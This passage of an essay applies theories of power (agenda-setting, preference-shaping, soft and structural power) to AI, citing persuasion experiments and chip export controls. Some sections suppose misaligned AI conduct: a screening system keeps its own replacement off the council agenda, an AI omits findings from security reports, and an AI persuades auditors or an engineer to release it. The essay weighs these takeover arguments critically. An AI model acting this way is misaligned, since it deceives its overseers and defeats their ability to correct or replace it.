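| Councillors 4–6 | Bus station, clinic, arena |
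| Councillors 7–9 | Clinic, arena, bus station |

The arena beats the bus station by 6 votes to 3, the bus station beats the clinic by 6 to 3, and the clinic beats the arena by 6 to 3. Each option therefore loses to one of the others, a pattern called a *voting cycle*.

If the chair first puts the bus station against the clinic, the bus station wins but then loses to the arena. If the chair starts with the arena against the clinic, the clinic wins but then loses to the bus station. If the chair starts with the arena against the bus station, the arena wins but then loses to the clinic. The chair can get any of the three results by holding back the option they want until the second vote. Nobody has to change their mind, and an observer who scored each vote separately would see the majority win every time.

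Councillors who anticipated this could vote strategically. If the first vote is between the bus station and the clinic, the six who prefer the clinic to the arena know that the bus station would then lose to the arena. They can all vote for the clinic, which will then beat the arena too. But a chair who expects this can still get the arena built by holding the vote between the arena and the clinic first. If the clinic won, it would then lose to the bus station, so the six councillors who prefer the arena to the bus station will vote for the arena, which will then beat the bus station too. The order still determines the result, as long as the chair can predict how the councillors will vote.

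This power depends on the cycle. If councillors 7 to 9 swapped their second and third choices, the bus station would beat both other options and win in any order. If nine councillors ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur only about 8 per cent of the time. But a chair who could keep the bus station off the ballot would not need a cycle, because the clinic would then beat the arena by 6 to 3. Choosing the shortlist therefore gives more reliable control than choosing the order.

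Cycles are much more common when the council is dividing money. Suppose each bloc represents one district and wants to get it as much of a $90 million budget as possible. A chair who favours the third district could propose these divisions one after another.

| Division of the budget ($ million) | Who prefers it to the division above |
|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 30 | (starting point) |
| 45 / 45 / 0 | Blocs 1 and 2 |
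| 50 / 0 / 40 | Blocs 1 and 3 |
| 0 / 10 / 80 | Blocs 2 and 3 |

Each proposal passes by 6 votes to 3, and after three votes the third district has nearly everything. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a similar result for decisions on two or more issues at once, such as spending on police and spending on parks. If each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal, a chair can lead the voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes, except in unusually balanced cases.

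Riker argued from such results that a majority vote can't reveal the will of the people, because the result may depend as much on who framed the choice as on what the voters want. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that the evidence for cycles in them was poor. McKelvey's chair is also unrealistically powerful. The chair has to know everyone's preferences and prevent anyone else from making a proposal, and the voters must not look ahead.

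Human chairs rarely know their colleagues well enough to plan such a sequence of votes. An AI system that had read every councillor's speeches and emails might predict their votes much better. It would still need the authority to decide what came to a vote, which the council could withhold.

### What an AI system could keep off the agenda

A council could easily hand over some of this authority without noticing. Suppose it receives 400 funding applications a year and uses an AI system to pick the ten that councillors will discuss. The councillors make every final decision, but they never see the other 390. A system that summarises residents' letters can leave out a complaint, and one that renews contracts unless someone objects can keep the council from ever discussing them.

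No council can discuss 400 applications properly, so somebody has to do this filtering, and before AI it was probably a clerk. To find out how much the system's choices matter, the council could read a random sample of the rejected applications. If it read 39 of the 390 and wanted to discuss four of them, it could estimate that it was missing about 40. That would be a large effect, but if the mistakes were random, they wouldn't favour anyone. The council should worry more if the four had something in common, such as all proposing to replace the AI system.

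*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) uses its title term for automated systems used to exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, distinguishes three ways of exercising power over someone. The first is to directly make their life better or worse, as a system does when it allocates public housing. The second is to change their options, as when a lender's software disables a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment. The last is to shape what they believe and want (the third face of power), for instance through search results or targeted advertising.

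Of these, changing people's options is the closest to the second face of power, but the two differ. The driver whose car won't start has lost an option but can still campaign for a law against such contracts. Exercising the second face of power would mean keeping that campaign from getting a hearing.

A case from the pandemic fits the second face of power better. Health authorities wanted to use smartphones to help trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19, but the apps needed a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple to work well. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar thinks that public health authorities should have been the ones to decide this trade-off. Governments could debate it, but they had no effective way to choose the other design without the companies' cooperation.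 The companies' power didn't depend on their software being intelligent.

Lazar suggests measuring power by its degree, scope and concentration, the last of which depends on how many people the power affects. AI may change concentration the most. A biased clerk affects one council, but if a thousand councils use the same system, the same issue may go undiscussed in all of them. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The chief executive of the company that made it could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once, which nobody could previously do without going through legislatures or higher courts.

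Lazar thinks an AI system can itself hold power, whereas Lukes reserves social power for agents we can hold responsible. For Lazar, a system very likely holds power if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. They may be less clear than he thinks, because a company that can retrain or withdraw a chatbot has considerable control over it, even if it can't predict each answer. The case is stronger for a system that thousands of organisations rely on and nobody could withdraw without chaos.

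### Is there a fourth face of power?

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI has added a fourth face of power to the existing three. They think earlier accounts assumed that human institutions, working at human speed, set the conditions in which people make decisions. AI systems can forecast what is about to happen and act on the forecast before anyone has considered the matter. Tumin and Edelmann call this *pre-emptive power*. Their examples include hospital models that identify high-risk patients, trading algorithms that reposition investments in milliseconds, and software that ranks the cases in an investigator's queue.

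These examples seem to fit the older categories. The investigator's queue is an agenda, so control over it belongs to the second face of power. When a bank's system predicts fraud and freezes an account, it makes a very fast decision against the customer. A self-driving car that avoids a traffic jam has power-to, but not necessarily power over anybody.

Acting on forecasts isn't new either. A council chair who knows how councillors will vote, and orders the options accordingly, exercises power over them. But in New Haven, Mayor Lee may have studied the commission's likely reactions because it had power over him. So being good at forecasting what others will do doesn't show who has power over whom.

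Tumin and Edelmann restate their claim in *AI Power at Tempo* (2026), arguing that power lies partly in systems that determine, before any formal decision, what people see, what gets priority and what happens by default. Bachrach and Baratz could have accepted most of that as a description of the second face. The paper applies the idea to eight cases, from policing to software engineering. These may well show that such control is common and important, but establishing a fourth face would require a case that the other three can't describe.

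Speed makes a practical difference. For the thirteen years that Gary didn't follow East Chicago's example, anyone could have compared the two cities and asked why. If a system discards an option in a fraction of a second and keeps no record, people have little chance to object and later researchers have nothing to compare. This is a good reason to require records of what AI systems discard, whether or not pre-emptive power is a separate kind of power.

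### Who sets the agenda in AI-assisted work?

AI companies use their own systems heavily, so they are a natural place to look for evidence. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building what it calls an automated research intern. This is a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

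In the same month, Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. They might overrate models' contributions, or count as leadership what a human manager would call competent assistance. But this bias would explain the increase only if it had grown much stronger between February and August.

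The two companies' statements are compatible, because people can choose a laboratory's priorities while an AI system leads many of the projects that follow from them. Whoever leads a project also sets a smaller agenda by deciding which experiments to run first and which results to report. If managers then choose next year's priorities from proposals that AI systems have drafted, the managers still make the final decision, but the AI systems have shaped their options, as the Board of Finance did when it prepared the budget the aldermen voted on.

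Neither figure measures how often this happens. One would need to know what share of the ideas that reached managers came from AI systems, how many ideas the systems dropped, and whether managers would have wanted to see the dropped ones. A laboratory could estimate this by having a few researchers work through the same material without AI and comparing the two lists of proposals. A large difference would mean that the systems were influencing the priorities, even if a person had approved every one.

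### Could an AI take over this way?

Suppose an AI system screens everything sent to the council and wants to avoid being replaced. It could leave out proposals to replace it and file complaints about its work under routine maintenance. If it were the councillors' only source of information, this might work for years. But councillors also talk to their neighbours, read newspapers and take calls from companies that sell rival systems. Once any councillor proposed a motion to switch the system off, it would have failed to keep its own replacement off the agenda, which was its main aim.

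Gary's smoke stayed off the agenda for a different reason. Everybody could see and smell it, but the city depended on U.S. Steel for jobs, and people could guess what might happen if they annoyed the company. An AI system could be in a similar position if a city could no longer produce a budget or run its water supply without it. Councillors might then avoid discussing whether to replace the system, even though they knew its faults. Its control over the agenda would rest on the city's dependence, and a takeover argument would have to explain how the city became so dependent.

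An AI that planned to use force would benefit most from agenda control beforehand. Karnofsky's scenario depends on a period in which AI systems earn money and acquire property while companies believe the systems still work for them. A system that wrote a company's internal security reports could help maintain that belief by leaving out whatever might prompt an investigation. This would be deception as well as agenda control, and it would protect the AI only until an investigator found another source. Reports in thousands of organisations might also share the same bias because they all used one model, even if no system had planned it. That could do great harm, but it would not be an AI takeover.

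A company may need less than an AI system does. If it mainly wants to avoid regulation, it can do so by keeping bills from reaching a vote, and it can survive people finding out. To dominate governments, it would also have to prevail when they decided to act against it. U.S. Steel could not stop Gary from passing a law in 1962, and a company or an AI system that controlled only the agenda would be just as vulnerable once someone raised the issue.

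## Can AI gain power by changing what people want?

An actor that keeps an issue off the agenda would be much safer if nobody wanted to raise it. The *third face of power* is shaping what people believe and want, which can secure their compliance without visible conflict. Lukes described it in *Power* (1974, revised in 2005 and 2021).

Lukes thought that Dahl and his critics Bachrach and Baratz had made the same mistake of looking for power only where there was conflict, open or hidden. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that if everyone seemed to accept the status quo, a political analyst couldn't tell whether the consensus was genuine, and might have to leave the question to a philosopher. Lukes replied that the most effective use of power is to stop conflict from arising at all. People may accept their place because they can't imagine another, think it natural, or believe that God arranged it.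 He had in mind mostly ordinary ways of preventing conflict, such as schools, the mass media and control over information.

David Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power* illustrates all three faces of power with a tax on estates worth more than $10 million. Suppose the US Senate rejects the tax by 56 votes to 44. That vote is the first face, and the rules that mean such a bill really needs 60 votes are the second. The third is that many middle-class and poor Americans oppose what they call the "death tax" because they think it might affect them, although hardly any of them will ever own $10 million. Hubert says wealthy interests deliberately cultivated this belief. But a poor voter might also know exactly who would pay the tax and oppose it because she thinks people should be free to leave their money to their children, and her vote would look the same as that of someone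 who thought the tax might affect her.

In 1974 Lukes defined power so that A has power over B only when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. By that definition, a doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking has influence but not power. The Circus Bazaar preface no longer requires harm to B's interests and describes power as the capacity to secure compliance, whether that leaves people better off, worse off or neither. An AI system that steered a whole country towards sensible pensions would therefore have a great deal of power under the newer definition, but none under the older one.

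Lukes never settled whether rational persuasion is a form of power. It seems to be one because the persuader causes someone to think something they would not otherwise have thought. But that person accepts the reasons freely, and the reasons, rather than the persuader, change their mind, so it also seems not to be power.

### Knowing people's interests better than they do

If power has shaped what someone wants, we can't use those wants to show that power has harmed them. Lukes therefore appeals to people's *real interests*, meaning what they would choose if they were relatively autonomous and, in particular, free of that power. He insists that identifying these interests is a question of evidence, and that the answer is up to the person subject to the power, not whoever holds it.

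The political theorist Ted Benton objected that B does not really get to decide what her interests are. Other people decide which conditions count and predict what she would choose in them, though those conditions may never exist. It is also hard to know when A's power has receded far enough, or whether a third party has taken A's place. And if B had grown up in a completely different society, she might be so different that her preferences would tell us little about the interests of the actual B. Colin Hay found the idea condescending because it portrays ordinary people as dupes and the academic as someone who can see what is good for them.

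Lukes concedes some of this. He no longer thinks there is a single correct list of anyone's real interests, because what counts as a real interest depends on what the analyst is trying to explain, and the analyst has to defend it as part of that explanation. In Gary, for example, steelworkers seemed to face a choice between clean air and their jobs. An analyst could say that their real interest was having both, which would have required pollution controls across the United States so that no town lost business by cleaning up. The analyst could say this without claiming to know the workers' deepest desires, just by noticing that someone had left them with two bad options.

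He also keeps the notorious term "false consciousness", but uses it to mean the power to mislead people, for instance by censoring information, lying, or making an arrangement look natural when it could be different. Nobody doubts that this happens, and believing that it does is not condescending in itself. People are never completely misled, either. A woman may understand that her society's standards of beauty are unfair and still have cosmetic surgery because it will help her career.

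Lukes's best evidence comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's writing about women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Some had said they valued traditions of deference to men, but they quickly changed their minds after joining women's development groups. They seem to have discovered what they wanted once they had alternatives. Benton's worry about third parties still applies, because the groups might have pressed their own views on new members, and Lukes accepts that one would have to rule this out.

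### People who only pretend to consent

The political scientist James Scott thought that Lukes and others had underestimated the people at the bottom of society. Scott studied slaves, serfs, low castes and peasants, and argued that they usually complied out of prudence. He quotes an Ethiopian proverb in which a wise peasant bows deeply to a passing lord and silently farts. The people he studied flattered their masters in public, but in private they told jokes about them, sang subversive songs and imagined a world with the positions reversed.

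Scott distinguished a thick version of the theory he was attacking, in which the dominated come to believe in the values that justify their position, from a thin version, in which they merely conclude that nothing can be done about it. He rejected both. He pointed out that slaves and peasants rebelled quite often even though they nearly always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

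Lukes has two good replies. First, Scott took most of his cases from societies that relied on open violence, where people had an obvious reason to pretend and were least likely to be taken in. Second, some people in a village can pretend while others believe, and one person can do some of both. Scott's evidence shows that apparent consent is sometimes fake, which is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that people never come to want what suits their rulers.

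Scott allowed for exceptions, such as prisons and thought-reform camps in which people have no private space to talk freely. Slaves, by contrast, could make fun of their master in their own quarters because he wasn't there. The exceptions may matter for AI because people who confide in an AI system that reports to their government, or who do most of their talking with it, would have fewer places to find out that others share their complaints.

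### How to tell whether someone has shaped a want

Lukes suggests watching what people do when power over them weakens or when they get a chance to escape it. When the Communist authorities loosened their control of Czechoslovakia in 1968, people's behaviour showed that much of their earlier agreement had not been genuine. In India, large numbers of untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised equality, although outsiders often thought the caste system rested on shared beliefs. Lukes admits that such evidence is indirect and never conclusive. An analyst also needs to identify the mechanism by which A shaped what B wants.

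The mechanism matters because people's wants can suit the powerful without anybody having shaped them. Jon Elster, a political theorist, described *adaptive preferences*, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Keith Dowding has argued that when dominated people willingly accept arrangements that suit someone else, the person who benefits may just be lucky. In a 2021 reply, Lukes maintained that such cases are more likely to involve power than luck, because power can work through inaction, without anyone intending it, and across generations. His view makes the third face broader but also harder to disprove, so anyone who attributes it to an AI company or an AI system should say what would count against the claim.

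Nine councillors who use an AI system for their budget might all say they would hate to lose it. They might be right that it is good. They might be pretending because they don't want to look old-fashioned. If all nine supported the system on a show of hands but only five did in a secret ballot, Scott's explanation would account for the other four. Or they might have got used to the system and forgotten that there were alternatives, in which case a few months without it might change their minds.

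To find out whether the system had shaped their views, one would need a comparison. Suppose that towns receive one of two AI advisers at random, and that 60 per cent of councillors with the first adviser want to privatise the buses, compared with 40 per cent of those with the second. Dahl's formula works for wants as well as actions, and the first adviser's power relative to the second is

M = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

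This shows influence, but the first adviser might just have explained the issue better. A researcher could then tell the councillors that this adviser had left out the cost of redundancies. If support fell back to 40 per cent, it had depended on the omission. If it stayed at 60, most of these councillors probably had other reasons, though some might now be unwilling to admit a mistake. The researcher can do this without knowing whether privatising buses is in the councillors' real interests.

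### Soft power

*Soft power* is the ability to get what one wants by attracting or persuading others. Joseph Nye introduced the term in 1990 to explain why countries sometimes follow the United States without being threatened or paid. He named three sources of a country's soft power: its culture, where others find it attractive; its political values, if it lives up to them; and its foreign policy, when others consider it legitimate.

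Hard and soft methods don't correspond to different faces of power. Nye argued that each can work through all three.

| | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| First face: prevailing in open decisions | A threatens or pays B to change course | A persuades B to change course |
| Second face: controlling the agenda | A uses force or payment to keep B's issue from coming up | B accepts the agenda because it regards the institution that sets it as legitimate |
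| Third face: shaping what people believe and want | A uses force or payment to change what B wants | A's example, culture or institutions change what B wants |

Hard power can turn into power over what others discuss and believe. The victors of the Second World War won by military force, then used their position to found the United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions. These institutions still limit what countries discuss and how, and many governments that had no say in their design now regard them as legitimate.

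Lukes calls soft power a cousin of his third face, but soft power also includes open argument. If an American diplomat uses accurate figures to convince her Brazilian counterpart that a treaty would help both countries, she has used soft power, but she has not harmed anyone's real interests and her counterpart knows what she was trying to do. The third face includes influence that nobody notices or intends, which interests Nye less because he writes mainly about how governments can get what they want. He also did not find the concept of false consciousness very useful. Lukes objects that the term "soft power" covers both winning people over and empowering them, when we need to know which is happening.

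Attraction is also easily confused with the resources that can produce it. A teenager in Tehran may love American films but detest American foreign policy. The films are then a resource that the State Department has failed to turn into support for that policy.

### What the experiments measured

Most experiments on AI and persuasion ask people for their opinion on an issue, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested 19 AI models on about 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. The methods that made models more persuasive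 also tended to make them less accurate. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained.

That left open whether AI was more persuasive than people who are skilled at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a person or an AI system without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion relative to the control.

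| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours of research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 |
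| AI systems (first two experiments) | Instructions to rely on information | 13.9 |

The humans competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

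The AI systems seem to have won by writing more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. This makes it hard to classify the result as either open persuasion or manipulation. Participants weighed the reasons they were given, but the sheer number of claims they couldn't check may have partly convinced them.

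In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. So AI can change what people do, at least when it costs them less than a pound. But it may not do so whenever it changes their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by five of the same researchers, found that the versions of a conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst way to get them to sign a petition.

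### From a shift in opinion to control

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

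Another effect faded faster, and one may not have faded at all. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with a bot representing the other political party made Americans feel almost 10 points warmer towards that party, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. By one measure, about a fifth of the effect remained a week later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that were at least as large after two weeks as on the first day, but the study had only about fifty participants and the two-week result was barely statistically significant.

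It is remarkable that a quarter of an hour of text from a stranger still has any effect ten months later, but the effect is far from control over what people want. A shift of 1.9 points is roughly the difference between rating a policy 50 and rating it 52. It also concerns an opinion about one policy, while someone who wanted lasting power would need to change views that people care about more and think about more often, such as whether machines should be in charge. And these participants had agreed to take part, were paid for their time and heard only one side, whereas most people in an election campaign would stop reading.

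The large unknown is repetition. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 13 points, and that a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. If the effects simply added up, the shift after many conversations would approach

13 / (1 − r).

With one conversation a month and r = 0.4, roughly what the 2025 study found, this comes to about 22 points. With daily conversations and r = 0.95, it comes to 260 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't simply add up. Later conversations must add less, because people have already heard the arguments or have little further to move. Estimating the total effect would require knowing how much less. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of people who discussed one topic with a chatbot over four weeks, notes that existing studies often measure attitudes right after a single exposure.

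According to *Tailored to you* (2026), about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults in recent surveys said they used AI every day. In the paper's own experiment, participants felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, whichever version they had. The study couldn't show that either change caused the other. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, although they made this choice right after the conversation.

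These results may matter more for power than changes in people's opinions about policy. A person who comes to prefer an AI's company will hear more from it and less from anyone who might disagree with it. This change in what she wants could increase the effect of everything the AI tells her later. Her preference may also be reasonable, if the AI treats her more kindly than her friends do.

### Who would gain from it?

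An AI system that people trust doesn't necessarily have power of its own. In the experiments, researchers chose which side the AI argued for, and it would have argued the other side just as readily. Leaving aside Lukes's doubts about machines, the system would hold power itself, rather than be an instrument of someone else's, only if its persuasion served goals that nobody gave it.

A misaligned system might not need to persuade many people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI will influence the humans who audit it. In their experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. Auditors are presumably harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion on British policy, but the figure can illustrate how much depends on the institution's rules. If all five members of a committee had to agree to release an AI, and each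 decided independently, its chance of convincing them would be 0.48⁵, or less than 3 per cent. If any one member could release it, the chance would be 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96 per cent. The AI might also get only one try, because a member who wasn't convinced could report the attempt.

A company that trains the system is in a stronger position. It needn't win any particular argument if it can decide which arguments its models will make. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest have equally good AI, the supplier could tilt the result by making its models less willing to argue for one side. A company can also steer people without arguing. The debate over *nudging*, which the Circus Bazaar preface summarises, concerns designs that influence choices without removing options, such as listing one pension first. Defenders say nudging helps people avoid mistakes,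 and critics say it exploits their weaknesses without their knowledge. An assistant that books flights, orders shopping and summarises news would have many more occasions to nudge than a pension form does.

Competition limits a company most. Users who can ask a second company's model may notice that the first company's model is evasive about, say, antitrust law. If the first company gets a reputation for this, it could lose the trust that its influence depends on. But users have to be curious enough to check, and people who are bad at spotting false claims in a conversation are unlikely to notice omissions. A slant shared by all the leading models would be even harder to notice.

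A state may also gain this kind of power when its companies' models are popular abroad. Some of these models are *open-weight*, which means the developer publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many open-weight models. A school in Nairobi that builds its tutoring software on a Chinese model may pass on that model's account of Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and an American model would bring its own assumptions. Local engineers who learn their trade on one country's models may also come to think well of that country.

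A state may gain soft power when people abroad adopt its AI models, but adoption alone doesn't show that it has. A school may choose a model because it is free, and people who buy a cheap foreign washing machine don't usually change how they vote as a result. Download counts are a common but unreliable measure of a model's popularity, because an automated system can download the same file hundreds of times, while a single download can serve a million people. Even an accurate count of users would measure a resource rather than the influence the state gains from it. To measure that influence, researchers would have to find out whether people who use the state's models come to see its policies as more legitimate, and whether their governments then act differently.

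Publishing a model's weights gives up control over it. Once others have copied the model, they can retrain it to remove any slant they dislike, and the state that exported it can't threaten to withdraw it. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can change its answers overnight or cut off a whole country. That allows more manipulation and stronger threats, but it also gives other governments more reason to distrust the model. Open models may therefore be better instruments of soft power because they give the exporting state so little hard power.

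### Do dominance arguments need the third face?

"Mass manipulation" turns up in many accounts of how AI could come to dominate, but it does quite different work in different accounts.

In Karnofsky's scenario and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, AI systems deceive people to avoid being stopped before they can use force. Lukes would probably put this under the third face of power, since he includes the power to mislead. But the deception doesn't change what people want. Employees whose company's AI has secretly turned against them still want to be safe, and they would switch it off if they knew. The AI needs them to hold one false belief only until it is ready to use force.

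A plan of this kind can therefore work even if persuasion fades over several months. An AI that needs an engineer to give it access to a server only has to convince her for ten minutes. It does not need to understand her real interests or make her love it. The same applies to Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation, at least where he uses it to explain how a confined system could get out. These arguments do require the AI to persuade particular people who may be on their guard, and an average shift across thousands of paid volunteers is weak evidence of whether it could.

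Arguments that AI would rule for decades with little force depend on the third face of power in its full sense. A government that used AI to make its citizens content with a dictatorship would have to change what they wanted on many subjects at once, keep doing so as their circumstances changed, and bring up new generations to want the same. If it got only the outward compliance that Scott described, it would still need police, and it might collapse quickly once the police stopped obeying orders, as several Communist governments did in 1989. No experiment has measured anything close to such a broad and lasting change in what people want. The results so far suggest that effects fade, probably in part because of what people hear from others afterwards.

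But a dictator could stop people from hearing other views. The Circus Bazaar preface describes how censorship can lead people to censor themselves, and how they may then come to accept the limits on what they can say. A government that had banned foreign models and required everyone's assistant to take the official line could repeat its message every day unopposed. The experiments' estimates of decay would then be a poor guide, because the participants still had a free press and relatives who argued with them. This strengthens the argument for lasting control of preferences, but the government would already need enough hard power to silence its rivals, so changing what people want would help it keep power more than gain it.

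A company without police could gain a censor's monopoly over what people hear only by being the source everyone prefers. If people came to prefer one AI assistant to all others, and increasingly to one another, they could end up hearing mostly from that assistant even though nobody had banned the alternatives. Unlike people living under a censor, they would be free to leave, but that freedom would protect them only as long as they still wanted to use it.

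## Can people lose power when no one takes it?

The only ferryman on a river has power over everyone who wants to cross it. If the river dries up, he loses that power, although nobody has taken it from him. Most of humanity could lose power in a similar way if AI systems became able to do everything that governments and companies now need people for. This could happen without anyone threatening people, keeping their complaints off an agenda or changing what they want.

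Political scientists use the term *structural power* for power that lies in the arrangements within which others must act, rather than in direct dealings with them. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes the British scholar Susan Strange, who summarized it as "the power to decide how things shall be done".

Strange (1988), in *States and Markets*, distinguished four structures through which such power works: security, production, finance and knowledge. Governments that rely on another country for protection tend to listen to it on other subjects, as West Germany listened to the United States during the Cold War. A carmaker that chooses where to build its factories also decides which towns get the jobs. The United States can borrow in dollars, which it can create, while many poorer countries have to borrow in currencies they can't create. Scientists who want colleagues abroad to read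 their papers usually have to write them in English, which suits American universities.

A later paper on her work, *Strangely inspired*, stresses that these structures interact. An AI company could have a position in all four. Investors' money pays for the chips used to train its models, and the same models might write software, answer schoolchildren's questions and help an army choose targets.

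### What "structural power" can mean

Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, found that scholars used the term for three different things. One of these, *indirect institutional power*, means deliberately shaping the rules under which others will later have to bargain. The victors of the Second World War did this when they gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council. Indirect institutional power is close to the second face of power.

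*Non-intentional power* is a large effect on others that nobody was aiming for. Around 1980 the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates to bring down American inflation. That made Mexico's dollar debts far more expensive, and in 1982 Mexico could no longer pay. Guzzini illustrates the idea with the saying that the grass under elephants' feet suffers equally whether they are fighting or making love.

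*Impersonal power* is a bias in the arrangements themselves. When jobs are scarce, for example, even employers who would never threaten anyone can pay workers less.

Critics say that people who write about impersonal power commit a "benefit fallacy" when they infer that someone has power because he benefits. A free-rider, for example, benefits from an arrangement that he can't control and that could end tomorrow. Guzzini accepts that benefiting from a system isn't the same as running it, but thinks it would be odd to describe power in a society without mentioning whom its arrangements favour. He also warns that "the United States won because of its structural power" may explain no more than "the United States won because of its resources", since neither shows how the advantage produced the result.

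Barnett and Duvall's *Power in International Politics* (2005) defines power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape people's capacity to control their own fate. It classifies power by whether it works directly or at a distance, and by whether it works between actors who already exist or in the relations that make them the kind of actors they are.

| | Between existing actors | In the relations that make actors what they are |
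|---|---|---|
| Direct | **Compulsory:** the World Bank lends to a government only if it changes its policy | **Structural:** the law makes one man an owner and another his slave |
| At a distance | **Institutional:** trade rules that rich countries wrote decades ago still favour them | **Productive:** the categories "civilian" and "combatant" protect some people in war and expose others |

Barnett and Duvall use "structural" more narrowly than Strange did, to describe positions that exist only in relation to each other. Nobody can be a slave-owner without slaves, and the owner's ability to sell a man comes from that relation, regardless of the owner's strength or intelligence.

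Like Dahl's measure, their definition doesn't depend on intention. Civilians who die when a bomb misses its target have experienced the bomber's power, even though he didn't mean to hit them.

### Who could cut off the supply of AI?

Advanced AI depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips used to train leading models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. To make them, TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, which print patterns using extreme ultraviolet light. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supply more than half of the world's rented cloud computing. Srivastava and Bullock (2024) argue in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* that the best models need so much data, computing power and talent that the largest technology firms have an advantage and can charge monopoly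 prices.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can use the concentration of global networks against others. These networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers join where many others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*. It can also deny others access, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

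Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based service through which thousands of banks send one another payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Cloud computing is the part of the AI supply chain that most resembles SWIFT. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer rents, and it can close the account. A chip seller normally has less control, because it can't see how a buyer uses the chips or take them back, and can only withhold future deliveries.

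Control over chip deliveries can still matter when everyone is expanding fast. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 advanced chips and double their stock every year. If one loses access to imports, it can keep using the chips it has as before, but after three years the other country has 800,000. If the country without imports learns to make 50,000 chips a year, it has 250,000 by then, a little under a third of the other's stock.

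In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the rules several times since. The restrictions made the best chips scarce in China. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. But the restrictions didn't stop DeepSeek from training a very good model that year. It used about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the original limits, and the United States didn't ban their export to China until late 2023. It is hard to say how much power the controls gave the United States, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

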